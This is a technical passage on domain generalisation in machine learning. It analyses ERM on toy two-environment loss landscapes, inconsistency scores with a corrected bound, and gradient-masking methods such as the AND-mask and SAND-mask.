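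Shahtalebi and colleagues' own experiments also show that ERM, which trains on the pooled loss, can find the shared pattern in a task designed to mislead it. They tested it on Spirals, a synthetic dataset from Parascandolo and colleagues in which one complicated pattern holds in every environment and each environment adds its own easy shortcut. ERM's average test accuracy was 45.8% when they chose the training settings using held-out data from the training environments, and 94.2% when they used data from the test environment. A real user would not have data from the test environment. The runs also differed in learning rate and network size as well as starting weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of initialisation.

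### Data shares

The calculation so far gives both environments equal weight. If A supplies a share p of the data and the training loss averages over examples, A's well contributes −4p to the height of the bump at u, and B's hill contributes 1 − p. The pooled loss becomes

L = 4 − g(θ − s) − (5p − 1)·g(θ − u).

The share does not affect the minimum at s, where the loss is always 3. As in the one-parameter example, u is a minimum only if p exceeds 0.2. It is deeper than the minimum at s only if p exceeds 0.4. The overlap between the bumps moves these thresholds by a few millionths at most. The last column of the table again uses starts spread evenly over the square.

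| A's share p | Pooled surface at u | Pooled loss at u | Starts that end at u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Hill | 4.50 | 0% |
| 0.20 | Flat | 4.00 | 0% |
| 0.21 | Minimum, shallower than s | 3.95 | 40% |
| 0.30 | Minimum, shallower than s | 3.50 | 48% |
| 0.40 | Minimum, as deep as s | 3.00 | 50% |
| 0.50 | Minimum, deeper than s | 2.50 | 51% |
| 0.90 | Minimum, deeper than s | 0.50 | 54% |

The size of the basin barely depends on the depth of the minimum, because the surface between the bumps is nearly flat and even a weak pull sets the direction of descent. When A's share rises from 20% to 21%, the pooled surface gains a dip only 0.05 deep, yet 40% of starts end in it. Raising the share from 21% to 90% makes the dip 70 times deeper but increases the proportion of starts that end there by only 14 percentage points. These figures are for descent with exact gradients. Practical training estimates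 the gradient from small batches of examples, and the resulting noise could move a model out of a dip as shallow as the one at 21%.

Between shares of 0.2 and 0.4, exact minimisation would always return s, while descent ends at u in up to half of the runs. Descent fails in this range because it gets stuck in an ordinary local minimum. A better optimiser would fix that, but it would make the results worse at shares above 0.4.

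One environment can influence the pooled minimum more than the others even when all have equal weight. *VIBR* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training agents to act on camera images, presents another toy landscape, with three equally weighted training domains and one test domain. Each domain has its own minimum and curvature. The global minimum of the average lies close to the minimum of one training domain, at (1, 1), because that domain has a large effect on the pooled loss. The paper describes this as overfitting to a single domain. In the two-bump landscape, A has the same kind of advantage at p = 0.5, since its well is four times as deep as B's hill is high.

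### Adding environments

Collecting data from more environments also changes the shares. With one copy of A and k copies of B, all weighted equally, A's share is 1/(k + 1). With two copies of B, s is already the deeper minimum. With three, the dip at u is only 0.25 deep, but 45% of starts in the square still end there. The fourth copy removes the minimum at u, as in the one-parameter example. Descent improves very unevenly, since the second and third copies each stop only about 3% of starts from ending at u, and the fourth stops the remaining 45%.

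This works because every copy of B counteracts A at u. An environment may instead be neutral there, with the loss 4 − g(θ − s). Pooling A with k neutral environments gives a dip at u of depth 4/(k + 1), which shrinks as k grows but never disappears. When k is greater than 3, s is the deeper minimum and exact minimisation succeeds. When k is 31, the dip is only 0.125 deep, but 43% of starts still end at u.

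When every environment has its own shortcut, each shortcut is probably close to irrelevant in the other environments. In Parascandolo and colleagues' synthetic dataset, two inputs carry the shared spiral pattern and 32 carry the shortcuts. Each environment gets one random list of 32 numbers, which appears unchanged in examples of one class and with its signs reversed in examples of the other. Two such lists are usually almost at right angles, so one environment's shortcut is of little use for predicting the labels in another. A linear rule can then combine the shortcuts of many environments without conflict, and by a standard counting argument, such a rule usually exists for up to about 64 environments.

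Parascandolo and colleagues increased the number of environments until ordinary training learned the spirals instead of the shortcuts, which first happened at 1,024 environments, judging by the best of five runs. That is far more than the four copies of B that suffice in the two-bump landscape. It is also far more than 64, perhaps because a network is not limited to linear rules. So the number of environments needed depends heavily on whether they contradict one another's shortcuts.

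Additional environments can also supply information that no single environment contains. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce a system's behaviour from recordings. Some of these systems have more than one long-run behaviour, depending on their initial state. A neuron, for instance, may fire repeatedly or stay at rest. Göring and colleagues treat the set of initial states that lead to each behaviour as an environment. The models they tested generally failed to reproduce the behaviour of an environment missing from the training data. They report that leading methods do well when the data contain enough information from every environment, so pooling helps in this case.

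### What drawn surfaces leave out

The surfaces in the two published landscapes and the two-bump version did not come from a dataset or network. The arithmetic can still describe a model's losses, because any pair of non-negative surfaces can belong to some model. If each environment has one observation with a target of zero, and the model outputs √L_A(θ) in A and √L_B(θ) in B, the squared errors are exactly L_A and L_B. But nobody would train such a model. In a real network, both losses come from the same weights and architecture, which restricts the pairs of surfaces that can occur together, but the toy landscapes were drawn without these restrictions.

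Surfaces computed from data can behave very differently. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) computes the landscape of a linear model on Gaussian data from two domains. One feature has the same relation to the label in both domains, while the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses. A model trained on one domain alone puts nearly all its weight on the shortcut, with best weights of about (0.0003, 0.499) in one domain and (0.0003, −0.499) in the other. Averaging the two landscapes cancels the terms that couple the two weights, and the pooled minimum is at (0.1, 0), with no weight on the shortcut.

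Here ERM reaches the invariant solution, which training on either domain alone would miss. Neither domain has a minimum at (0.1, 0), so this is an unshared minimum of the compromise kind, but it is the one we want. If one domain supplied more of the data, the shortcut's correlations would no longer cancel, and the pooled solution would use the shortcut. In the two-environment regression, the shortcut has the same sign in both training environments, so no split of the data between them would make its correlations cancel.

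The drawings also rest on the assumption that the shared minimum is the good one. The two-bump formulas don't connect s to any feature. Two environments can share a shortcut, as two hospitals might if they used the same make of scanner, and their surfaces would then both have a minimum at a solution that fails elsewhere. L_A and L_B don't constrain the loss in a third environment, which could have a hill at s, so calling s "invariant" is an assumption about environments that the landscape doesn't include.

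Finding the same pattern in a real network's loss would not prove much either. In *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) searched for pictures in the loss surface of a small image classifier. They placed a picture of about 50 by 50 pixels on a plane through the space of weights, so that each pixel represented one setting of all the network's weights. They then moved the plane until the loss was low at the black pixels and high at the white ones. To their surprise, they found every pattern of adequate size that they tried, on both of their datasets. On one dataset, the patterns looked almost the same in the training loss and the test loss.

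A slice with a deep well and a shallow dip therefore very likely exists in many networks. Skorokhodov and Burtsev used one loss at a time, so they did not test whether a single slice can have a well in one environment and a hill in another. Because they searched for their slices, their results also don't show whether ordinary training ever passes through such a region.

A minimum on a slice need not be a minimum of the full loss, either. Suppose the two-bump model has a third parameter, and that near u the curvature along it is 1 in A and −3 in B, so the average is −1. In the two-dimensional drawing u still looks like a minimum, but in three dimensions it is a saddle, and descent would leave it after any small disturbance. In a network with a million parameters, B's negative curvature could outweigh A's positive curvature in any of a million directions, and u can remain a minimum only if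 the average curvature is nonnegative in all of them.

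## Measuring whether environments share a minimum

In both published landscapes, we can tell the shared minimum from the unshared one by looking at each environment's loss separately. Parascandolo and colleagues measure that difference with an inconsistency score, based on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that good explanations are hard to vary. A solution is easy to vary, and gets a high score, if changing its parameters can leave the loss in one environment unaffected while sharply raising the loss in another.

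### The inconsistency score

The score applies to a point θ*, normally one where training on the pooled data has converged, and it depends on a tolerance ε > 0. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose an environment e and find the largest connected region around θ* in which its loss stays within ε of L_e(θ*). Call this region N_e. On e's data, every point in it is about as good as θ*.
2. Choose an environment e′ and find the point in N_e where its loss is furthest from L_e(θ*).
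3. Repeat this for every pair of environments and keep the largest difference.

As a formula,

I(θ*) = max |L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ*)|, over all pairs (e, e′) and all θ in N_e.

In the two-bump landscape, L_A is 0 and L_B is 5 at the unshared minimum u. Because this gap exists at u itself, the score is 5 for any ε. At the shared minimum s, both environments have the same dip, so L_B rises by ε wherever L_A does, and the score is ε. For ε = 0.1, the score is 5 at u and 0.1 at s.

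The score works only if the region N_A is connected. L_A is 3 at s and also on a ring around u, partway up the side of A's well, where L_B is 4.25. If N_A included the ring, the score at s would be at least 1.25 however small ε was. N_A excludes the ring because L_A rises to at least 3.93 on every path there from s. Once ε exceeds 0.93, N_A extends to the well, and the score at s jumps to about 1.5. So ε has to be smaller than the height of the barriers between minima, which is hard to find in a real network.

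In the landscape where both minima have zero loss, the environments' losses are equal at the unshared minimum, so only the surrounding region can show that the environments do not share it. In the simplified version of that landscape, the score at the unshared minimum is infinite because L_B grows without limit along A's valley. At the shared minimum, the score is about ε for small ε.

Parascandolo and colleagues also define a score for a learning algorithm, Invariant Learning Consistency (ILC). It is the negative of the expected inconsistency score at the point where the algorithm converges, averaged over random starting points:

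ILC = −E[I(θ*)].

In the two-bump landscape with ε = 0.1, gradient descent has an ILC of −2.62 if the starts are spread evenly over the square, because 51.4% of runs end at u. If they cluster near zero, 66% of runs end at u and the ILC is −3.33. ILC therefore depends on the initialisation as well as the algorithm.

### The two-neuron network

Parascandolo and colleagues test the definition on the network described earlier, which fits a staircase with one sigmoid neuron for each step. At the weights they give, the mean squared error is about 0.046 in A and 0.007 in B. Most of A's error arises because the first neuron switches on slightly late. (The labels on the paper's figure have −45 in place of −50 for θ₂, which would cut A's error to about 0.003.)

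The second neuron's output never exceeds about 10⁻¹¹ in A, so changing its output weight, θ₆, from 1 to −0.5 keeps the network inside N_A. The change raises B's error to about 1.06, so the score is at least 1.

The score is infinite. Multiplying θ₃ and θ₄ by the same large number makes the second neuron's step sharper without moving it, and brings the neuron's output in A even closer to zero. We can then make θ₆ as large as we like with almost no effect on A, while B's error grows roughly with the square of θ₆. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore call the solution "maximally inconsistent".

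But the same argument can give a good solution an infinite score. Suppose the network has a third neuron with an output weight of zero. Its input weights affect neither loss, so we can set them to make the neuron switch on sharply at x = 0.75, and then increase its output weight. A's loss hardly changes, while B's grows without limit. This works whatever the other neurons compute, even if it is exactly the right function. A network with more neurons than it needs could therefore have an infinite score at every solution that leaves one of them unused.

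One way around this is to limit the region to points within a fixed distance ρ of θ*, as Shin, Bae and colleagues (2024) do in *Unknown Domain Inconsistency Minimization for Domain Generalization*. The result then depends on ρ as well as ε. They also compare the two losses at the same point, using |L_e′(θ) − L_e(θ)|, and minimise the score during training, whereas Parascandolo and colleagues used it only as a measure.

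### Curvature ratios

Near a minimum that both environments share, the score has a simple form. Suppose both losses are zero at θ* and both Hessians are diagonal, with positive curvatures αᵢ in A and βᵢ in B. Moving a distance x along parameter i raises L_A by ½αᵢx², so the move stays in N_A as long as x² is at most 2ε/αᵢ. At that limit, L_B has risen by ε·βᵢ/αᵢ. Combining several directions gives a weighted average of their ratios, so the largest rise comes from moving along the parameter with the largest ratio. Including the same calculation with A and B exchanged,

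I(θ*) = ε × the largest of all the ratios βᵢ/αᵢ and αᵢ/βᵢ.

Equal curvatures give a score of ε, and crossing valleys again give an infinite one.

The formula also explains why a flat minimum need not be consistent. If training makes A's loss ten times flatter along some parameter and leaves B's unchanged, β/α becomes ten times larger. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat minima by minimising the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters. Shin and colleagues argue that applying SAM to the training domain does little to reduce the inconsistency score, and support this with measurements on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

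Subtracting curvatures can rank pairs of environments differently from taking their ratio. Curvatures of 0.01 and 1 differ by only 0.99 but have a ratio of 100, while curvatures of 100 and 110 differ by 10 but have a ratio of 1.1. *Moment Alignment*, a 2025 paper on matching gradients and Hessians, uses a measure based on subtraction, the squared distance between each environment's Hessian and the mean Hessian. When it trained a linear classifier on the celebrity faces, the distance between Hessians fell sharply near step 4,000 and accuracy on the worst group rose. But the penalty on gradient differences took effect at the same step, so the curvature penalty may not have caused the improvement.

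### Arithmetic and geometric means

Parascandolo and colleagues contrast the pooled Hessian, which is an arithmetic mean, with the geometric mean, which for diagonal Hessians has the entries √(αᵢβᵢ). The arithmetic mean works like a logical OR, since it is positive if either curvature is, while the geometric mean works like a logical AND, since it is positive only if both are. For the crossing valleys diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), the geometric mean is zero in every direction.

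Their illustration uses H_A = diag(0.05, 1) and H_B = diag(1, 0.05):

| | Hessian | Determinant | Area of ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each environment | diag(0.05, 1) or diag(1, 0.05) | 0.050 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean | diag(0.525, 0.525) | 0.276 | 1.65 |
| Geometric mean | diag(0.224, 0.224) | 0.050 | 0.70 |

The ellipse is the curve θᵀH⁻¹θ = 1, which is longest in the direction where the loss is steepest. Its area is π√det(H). The paper gives the arithmetic mean's "volume" as 5 times that of the originals, which is close to the ratio of the determinants, 5.5, but the ratio of the areas is only 2.35. The appendix also uses the determinant instead of the area. It reports a factor of 25 for a version with 0.01 in place of 0.05, but the areas differ by a factor of 5. The qualitative point still holds, because the geometric mean preserves the area and the arithmetic mean enlarges it.

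For these quadratic losses, descending a surface with the geometric-mean Hessian is the same as taking the geometric mean of the environments' gradient magnitudes and keeping their common sign. This slows descent in directions where the curvatures differ. In the example above, descent takes about 2.35 times as long with small steps but ends at the same minimum. The slower pace can help if it gives an invariant feature time to fit the data before a shortcut does. If one environment's curvature is zero in some direction, movement in that direction stops. In practice, Parascandolo and colleagues replace the geometric mean with the AND-mask, which updates a parameter only if enough environments agree on the sign of its gradient.

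### The bound on the score

Parascandolo and colleagues also state an upper bound on the score, in terms of the two means:

I(θ*) ≤ 2ε × (det of arithmetic mean / det of geometric mean)².

The factor of 2 in the stated bound is too small. For a single parameter with curvature 1 in environment A and 100 in environment B, the score is 100ε. The arithmetic mean of the curvatures is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10, so the bound is 2ε × 5.05², or about 51ε. The version that Shin and colleagues use gives a score of 99ε, which also exceeds the bound.

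A factor of 4 fixes the bound. Let r be the larger curvature divided by the smaller, and let m be the arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean. Then

r ≤ r + 2 + 1/r = (1 + r)²/r = 4m².

With more parameters, the ratio of determinants is the product of the separate values of m. Each value is at least 1, so the product is at least as large as any one of them, and the bound still holds. The published proof is nearly the same, but it takes the square root of the score without taking the square root of ε, and the 2 in its last line should become a 4 when squared. The ICLR 2021 version still has the factor of 2.

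For one parameter, the stated bound fails whenever r exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.41. It holds in the two cases the paper checks, equal curvatures and zero curvature in one environment. It also holds in the two-parameter illustration, where the score is 20ε and the stated bound is 61ε.

Even the corrected bound is of little use for a large network. The score depends only on the worst direction, whereas the ratio of determinants multiplies the discrepancies in all directions. If a model has 1,000 parameters and B's curvature is 1.5 times A's along each direction, the score is 1.5ε and the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁸ε. The curvature ratios are more informative.

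### Diagonal Hessians and equal losses

Parascandolo and colleagues justify the diagonal assumption with earlier findings that the diagonal dominates a neural network's Hessian at the end of training. The formula for the score doesn't depend much on this assumption, because for any two positive definite Hessians, some change of coordinates makes both diagonal. The curvature ratios then become the eigenvalues of H_A⁻¹H_B.

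The assumption matters when someone computes only the diagonal entries, because the inconsistency may lie elsewhere. If we rotate the two ellipses in the example by 45 degrees, the Hessians become

[[0.525, 0.475], [0.475, 0.525]] and [[0.525, −0.475], [−0.475, 0.525]].

The score is still 20ε, even though their identical diagonals suggest a score of ε. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021), which proposes a training penalty based on the variance of gradients, compares only the diagonals to reduce computation.

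They drop a different assumption, that both losses are zero at θ*, which they call "strong". If θ* is still a minimum in every environment and the losses are bowl-shaped around it, their version of the score is the largest value, over all pairs (A, B), of

L_B(θ*) − L_A(θ*) + ε × (largest βᵢ/αᵢ).

The first term doesn't shrink with ε, so it can easily outweigh the second. Ramé and colleagues trained a network with ERM on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to different degrees in two training environments. The squared difference between the environments' losses was about 0.01, so the losses differed by about 0.1. With ε = 0.001, the curvatures would have to differ by a factor of 100 for the second term to be as large as the first.

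A good solution can have different losses across environments, since one environment may have noisier labels. In the two-environment regression, the invariant weights (1, 0) have a risk of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, because those are the variances of the label noise. Their inconsistency score is 3 for small ε. The pooled weights (2/7, 5/7), which rely mostly on the shortcut, score about 1.53, so choosing the more consistent solution would favor the shortcut. Parascandolo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a single function gives the target for each input in every environment, which rules out label noise.

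The pooled weights are a compromise at which neither environment has a minimum. The environments' risks there are 0.592 and 0.837, a difference of only 0.245. But the points where the first environment's risk is close to 0.592 form a ring around that environment's minimum. The ring passes through the weights (5/7, 2/7), where the second environment's risk is 2.12, so the score is 2.12 − 0.592 = 1.53. The version by Ramé and colleagues would not capture this larger difference, because it assumes that every environment's gradient is zero at θ*.

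### Shortcuts in every training environment

The score compares training environments with one another, so a shortcut that works equally well in all of them does not raise it. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) describes experiments with a similar shortcut, a marker added to images of handwritten digits. The marker's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, is between 0.83 and 0.87 in every training environment.

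A simple model shows how small the score can be in such a case. Let the label and the marker each be +1 or −1, and suppose they agree 83% of the time in environment A and 87% in environment B. If the model predicts w times the marker, the expected squared errors are

L_A = 1 − 1.32w + w² and L_B = 1 − 1.48w + w².

The loss surfaces of the two training environments have equal curvature. The pooled minimum is at w = 0.7, where the losses are 0.566 and 0.454, and the inconsistency score is about 0.11 for very small ε. In a new environment where the marker agrees with the label only 13% of the time, the loss at w = 0.7 is 2.53, while always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. If the marker were equally reliable in both training environments, their loss surfaces would be identical, and the score would fall to ε.

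*Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the same gap between training and testing for IRM, which looks for a predictor that is optimal across the training environments, though the predictor has to work across a larger set. Shin and colleagues try to narrow the gap by including unseen domains in the score. Their theoretical bound on the average loss over all domains uses the largest inconsistency with any domain, seen or unseen. They have no data from the unseen domains, so they imitate those domains by changing the training inputs slightly, in whichever direction makes the losses differ most. If the changes are too small to remove or reverse a marker, the altered images still contain the shortcut.

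## Masking gradients on which environments disagree

An inconsistency score can distinguish a shared minimum from an unshared one after training, but it does not change where training ends. A gradient mask is meant to change the endpoint by comparing the environments' gradients at every step and blocking the update of any parameter on which the gradients disagree. Parascandolo and colleagues derive the simplest such rule, the AND-mask, from the geometric mean.

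### From the geometric mean to the AND-mask

Taking the geometric mean of the environments' gradients for each parameter slows or stops the updates on which the environments differ. If two environments have gradients of 0.05 and 1, the geometric mean is 0.22, while the arithmetic mean is 0.525. If either gradient is 0, the geometric mean is also 0 and the parameter does not change.

Parascandolo and colleagues list four practical problems with using the geometric mean. It is undefined when the gradients' signs differ, which is common away from a minimum. If a parameter's gradient is zero in one environment, that parameter isn't updated, however many other environments agree. The calculation needs logarithms to be numerically stable, which adds computation. Finally, optimisers such as Adam rescale each gradient component by its recent size, which removes most of the difference between the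 arithmetic and geometric means unless a component is exactly zero.

The AND-mask therefore keeps the zeros and drops the rest. A parameter gets the ordinary average gradient if enough environments agree on its sign, and no update otherwise. For m environments and an agreement threshold τ between 0 and 1, the mask for parameter j is

Mⱼ = 1 if |Σₑ sign(∂Lₑ/∂θⱼ)| ≥ τm, and 0 otherwise.

At least m(1 + τ)/2 of the m environments have to agree on the gradient's sign. With ten environments and a threshold of τ = 0.8, nine have to agree. A threshold of zero gives ordinary averaging. With two environments and no zero gradients, every positive threshold has the same effect, because the two signs either match or cancel.

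One training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each environment's loss separately.
2. For each parameter, add up the signs and compare the total with τm.
3. Average the gradients, and set the components that fail the test to zero.
4. Pass the result to the optimiser.

In the chess model, arrows and handwriting each have a nonzero gradient in only one book. At the start, the gradient signs for each therefore add up to −1 across the two training books, and any threshold above 0.5 blocks both weights. Only the chess weight moves, and training ends at (0, 0, 1), with zero loss on the third book as well. Masking also works when the chess cue is a tenth as strong, the case where ordinary training ended with 98% shortcuts, but the loss then falls about 51 times more slowly than with averaging.

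The mask only stops shortcuts from growing. If the weights on arrows and handwriting start at 0.3, they stay there, the chess weight rises to 0.7, and the loss on the third book is 0.09. Parascandolo and colleagues got their most robust results by combining the mask with a penalty on large weights. They say the penalty helps suppress neurons that happen to respond to the shortcuts when training starts.

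Common deep-learning libraries add up the gradients in a batch before a mask can compare them. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore compared signs over time in an experiment on CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels. Each batch came from one level, and a parameter moved only if the running average of its gradient's sign had an absolute value of at least τ. In their five best runs, that average covered roughly the last three to seven batches, and τ was between 0.36 and 0.47. These settings are quite permissive, since by a normal approximation, a parameter whose gradient had a random sign would still pass about 15% to 30% of the time.

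### Convergence and random gradients

Parascandolo and colleagues prove two propositions about the mask. Proposition 1 concerns convergence. Let K bound how fast the pooled gradient can change, and let the learning rate η be at most 1/K. After k steps from θ₀, masked descent has visited at least one point where

‖M ⊙ ∇L‖² ≤ 2L(θ₀)/(ηk),

where ⊙ multiplies component by component. The proof is short. Each step lowers the pooled loss by at least η/2 times the squared length of the masked gradient, and a non-negative loss can't fall by more than its starting value.

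But the masked gradient is what shrinks, and it is also zero wherever the mask blocks every component, so even a run whose parameters never change satisfies the proposition.

Proposition 2 is about gradients that carry no shared signal. Suppose each environment's gradient has n components, all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average gradient over m environments has an expected squared length of n/m. With the mask, the expected squared length falls exponentially in m, provided that the threshold stays above zero. At threshold 1, a component survives only if its sign is the same in all m environments, which has probability 2/2ᵐ.

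| Environments | Components that survive, τ = 0.5 | Components that survive, τ = 1 | Squared length at τ = 1, relative to plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 36% |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.008 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.00003 | 0.03% |

With two environments, the mask barely shortens a random gradient, because the half of the components it removes are mostly ones in which opposite signs had already cancelled. The exponential protection becomes useful only with eight or more environments.

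If the chess model were a real network, the gradient for arrows in book B would be a small number of random sign, not exactly zero. With two books, the signs would match on about half of the steps. The arrow weight would get its full average gradient on those steps, so the mask would slow the shortcut down by a factor of two. With 16 books, only one of which had arrows, the signs would all match about once in 32,768 steps.

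Parascandolo and colleagues tested for this filtering in a randomly initialised network, using 16 environments of their spirals dataset. They shuffled some of the inputs to separate the gradient due to the spirals from the gradient due to the shortcuts. Without a mask, the average gradient correlated at about 0.4 with the spirals' gradient. As they raised the threshold, the shortcuts' contribution faded, and near τ = 1 most of the surviving components carried signal from the spirals. A reversed mask, which kept only the components with conflicting signs, did the opposite. The sign test therefore picks out a shared pattern here, at least at the start of training and when each environment has its own unrelated shortcut.

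Rescaling the gradient after masking can undo the mask's protection. To make up for the lost magnitude, Parascandolo and colleagues often multiply the surviving components in a layer by the total number of components divided by the number that survived. If the gradients are random and there are 16 environments, a layer with 65,536 weights keeps two components on average, and the rule then multiplies each by 32,768. For very large layers, they suggest a milder rule or a cap on the gradient.

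### Dead zones in the two-bump landscape

In the two-bump landscape, environment A has a deep well at u, where environment B has a hill. At (−0.9, −0.9), close to u, each component of the gradient is 1.54 in A and −0.38 in B. The signs differ, so any positive threshold blocks updates to both parameters. The point is therefore in a dead zone, where the model doesn't move even though each component of the pooled gradient is 0.58.

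The mask does keep descent from moving towards u. The gradients satisfy

(∇L_A + 4∇L_B)/5 = −∇g(θ − s),

and the right-hand side is the gradient of a landscape that contains only the shared dip. If A and B agree on a component's sign, that landscape has the same sign, so every update that passes the mask moves the parameter towards s. A run with small steps therefore either ends at s or stalls.

How often it stalls depends on the starting points:

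| Starting points | Averaging: ends at s | Averaging: ends at u | Mask: ends at s | Mask: stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the square | 49% | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| Normal around zero, standard deviation 0.1 | 34% | 66% | 10% | 90% |

For starts near zero, the mask is worse at finding s than averaging is. The origin is inside the dead zone, with slopes of 0.22 in A and −0.15 in B, and the 90% of runs that stall never take a step. Their pooled loss is about 3.95, just below the 4 of the surrounding plain, so the failure is easy to notice. A model that starts near u is harder to diagnose because its pooled loss is already low. It can't reach s either, whatever the threshold, because masked descent never raises the pooled loss, which is 3 at s and less than 3 within about 0.45 of u.

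Momentum, which adds a share of the previous update to the current one, can carry a moving model some way into a dead zone, but it doesn't help a model that starts in one, because there is no previous update to add.

In a dead zone, noise makes the AND-mask behave like a slower version of ordinary training, so the model moves, but not in a useful direction. Suppose each environment's gradient comes from a small batch and has independent noise of the same size. The signs will sometimes match by chance, and when they do, the shared sign is more often that of the larger gradient, because noise flips the smaller one more easily. The masked update therefore points, on average, the same way as the pooled update, which at the origin is towards u. The average step is about a fifth as long as the pooled one when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 82% as long when the noise is very large.

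Changing the initialisation is more promising, because runs that start farther from zero escape more often. But choosing a good region to start from would require knowing roughly where s is.

### Agreement on the wrong solution

A mask that checks only signs cannot detect when environments agree on the direction and differ only in steepness. With the Hessians diag(0.05, 1) and diag(1, 0.05), the gradients are (0.05θ₁, θ₂) and (θ₁, 0.05θ₂). Their signs match everywhere except on the axes, where a component is zero in both. The AND-mask therefore passes every component at any threshold, and training follows the same path as it would with averaging and reaches the same minimum, whose inconsistency score is 20ε. The geometric mean would at least have slowed the descent. The AND-mask keeps only the geometric mean's zeros, so it loses the information about curvature that motivated it.

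The mask does worse on the two-environment regression. At the invariant weights (1, 0), both losses fall as the shortcut weight b grows, so the mask lets training leave the invariant solution. The slopes along a always have the same sign in both environments, so masked descent can only stop where a + b = 1 and the slopes along b either have opposite signs or include a zero. These points have b between 0.5 and 0.8, the same range that reweighting the environments gave. Starting from zero weights, masked descent with small steps ends at about (0.43, 0.57). After the shortcut changes sign, the risk of this solution is 4.1, compared with 5.5 for the pooled solution and 1 for the invariant one.

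*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) reports results that seem to conflict with this. One of its six small test problems extends the same regression to five causes and five effects of the label, with three environments. They measured the error after shuffling the effects, which makes them useless for predicting the label. In the least noisy environment, the AND-mask had an error of 0.11, ERM had 1.62, and an oracle trained on shuffled effects had 0.05. The mask was also close to the oracle in the other two environments.

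The choice of environments probably explains the difference. Aubin and colleagues set the noise variances to 0.1, 1.5 and 2. In a version with one cause and one effect, the best shortcut weight for the first environment is 0.09. Masked descent from zero with unanimous agreement stops soon after passing that value, at about 0.16, while the pooled solution is 0.55. So an environment with almost no label noise stops the shortcut weight from growing while it is still small. When every environment has a lot of noise, as in the regression above, none of them stops it this early.

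### Dependence on axes

The AND-mask compares gradients one parameter at a time, so its effect depends on which quantities the parameters represent. For example, in the crossing valleys ½θ₁² and ½θ₂², A's gradient is (θ₁, 0) and B's is (0, θ₂). Each component is zero in one environment, so a threshold above 0.5 blocks all movement from any starting point.

Rotating the landscape by 45 degrees gives

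L_A = ¼(θ₁ + θ₂)² and L_B = ¼(θ₁ − θ₂)².

The gradients are now ½(θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁ + θ₂) and ½(θ₁ − θ₂, θ₂ − θ₁). Their signs agree for θ₁ when |θ₁| > |θ₂| and for θ₂ when |θ₂| > |θ₁|, so the parameter with the larger absolute value shrinks while the mask holds the other fixed. From (1, 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.2, θ₁ falls by 10% per step until it reaches 0.48. Then θ₂ falls to 0.45, θ₁ moves again, and the model zigzags down to the crossing point at the origin. It stops early only if it lands exactly on a diagonal, where |θ₁| = |θ₂|.

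Training with the mask now reaches the crossing instead of being blocked entirely, even though the environments and the achievable losses are the same. Which behaviour is better depends on the problem. Blocking is better if the crossing is a patchwork of shortcuts. But in the earlier regression, where each environment varies only one input, the crossing is at the true weights (2, 3), and a mask that blocks all movement prevents the model from learning anything.

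Aubin and colleagues tested for this by applying a fixed random rotation to the inputs of each problem. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020), which uses four of the six problems, notes that such mixing makes it hard to build an invariant predictor from a few of the observed inputs. One problem is a linear version of the spirals task, with a weak shared signal and strong shortcuts that differ between environments. With three environments, the AND-mask's average error was about 0.34 on the original inputs and 0.47 on the rotated ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The results on the original inputs varied a lot between repetitions (standard deviation 0.22). The evidence is clearer with about six environments, where the AND-mask and IRM both came close to the best achievable error on the original inputs, but only IRM did so after rotation.

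On the regression problem, rotation made little difference. The AND-mask's errors in the two noisier environments rose by about 6%, and it still did much better than ERM. So the AND-mask does depend on the axes, but how much this hurts its performance varies with the problem.

### The SAND-mask

Shahtalebi and colleagues designed the SAND-mask, short for "smoothed AND", to require similar magnitudes as well as matching signs, and to remove dead zones. Their mask gives each parameter a weight between 0 and 1. Let aⱼ be the absolute value of the average sign, and let vⱼ be the variance of the environments' gradients divided by their squared mean. The weight is

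Mⱼ = max(0, tanh((aⱼ − τ)/vⱼ)).

Gradients of 0.9 and 1.1 have a variance ratio of 0.01, which gives a weight of about 1 at a threshold of 0.9. Gradients of 0.05 and 1 have a ratio of 0.82 and a weight of about 0.12. Unlike the AND-mask, the SAND-mask therefore depends on the difference in steepness. In the example with Hessians diag(0.05, 1) and diag(1, 0.05), the SAND-mask slows descent by a factor of about eight. Descent still ends at the same minimum, so the slowdown helps only if the model can learn something better in the meantime.

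The SAND-mask still has dead zones. If two environments have gradients of opposite sign, aⱼ is 0, so the argument of tanh is negative for any positive threshold and the weight is exactly zero, as in the AND-mask. With more environments, the SAND-mask passes a component only if aⱼ is greater than τ, while the AND-mask also passes it when they are equal, so at the same threshold the SAND-mask's dead zones are at least as large. At τ = 1, the SAND-mask blocks every update, even when all environments agree. At τ = 0, where the AND-mask becomes ordinary averaging, the SAND-mask still blocks a component if two environments have opposite signs.

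The implementation in DomainBed, a widely used code library for testing domain generalisation, divides by the plain variance instead of the variance ratio and adds an adjustable constant. With that constant at 1, gradients of 0.05 and 1 get a weight of 0.22, but gradients a tenth the size, 0.005 and 0.1, get a weight of 1. As gradients shrink during training, the weight stops depending on differences in magnitude, and this version becomes an AND-mask. Gradients with opposite signs still get a weight of zero.

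### Later agreement rules

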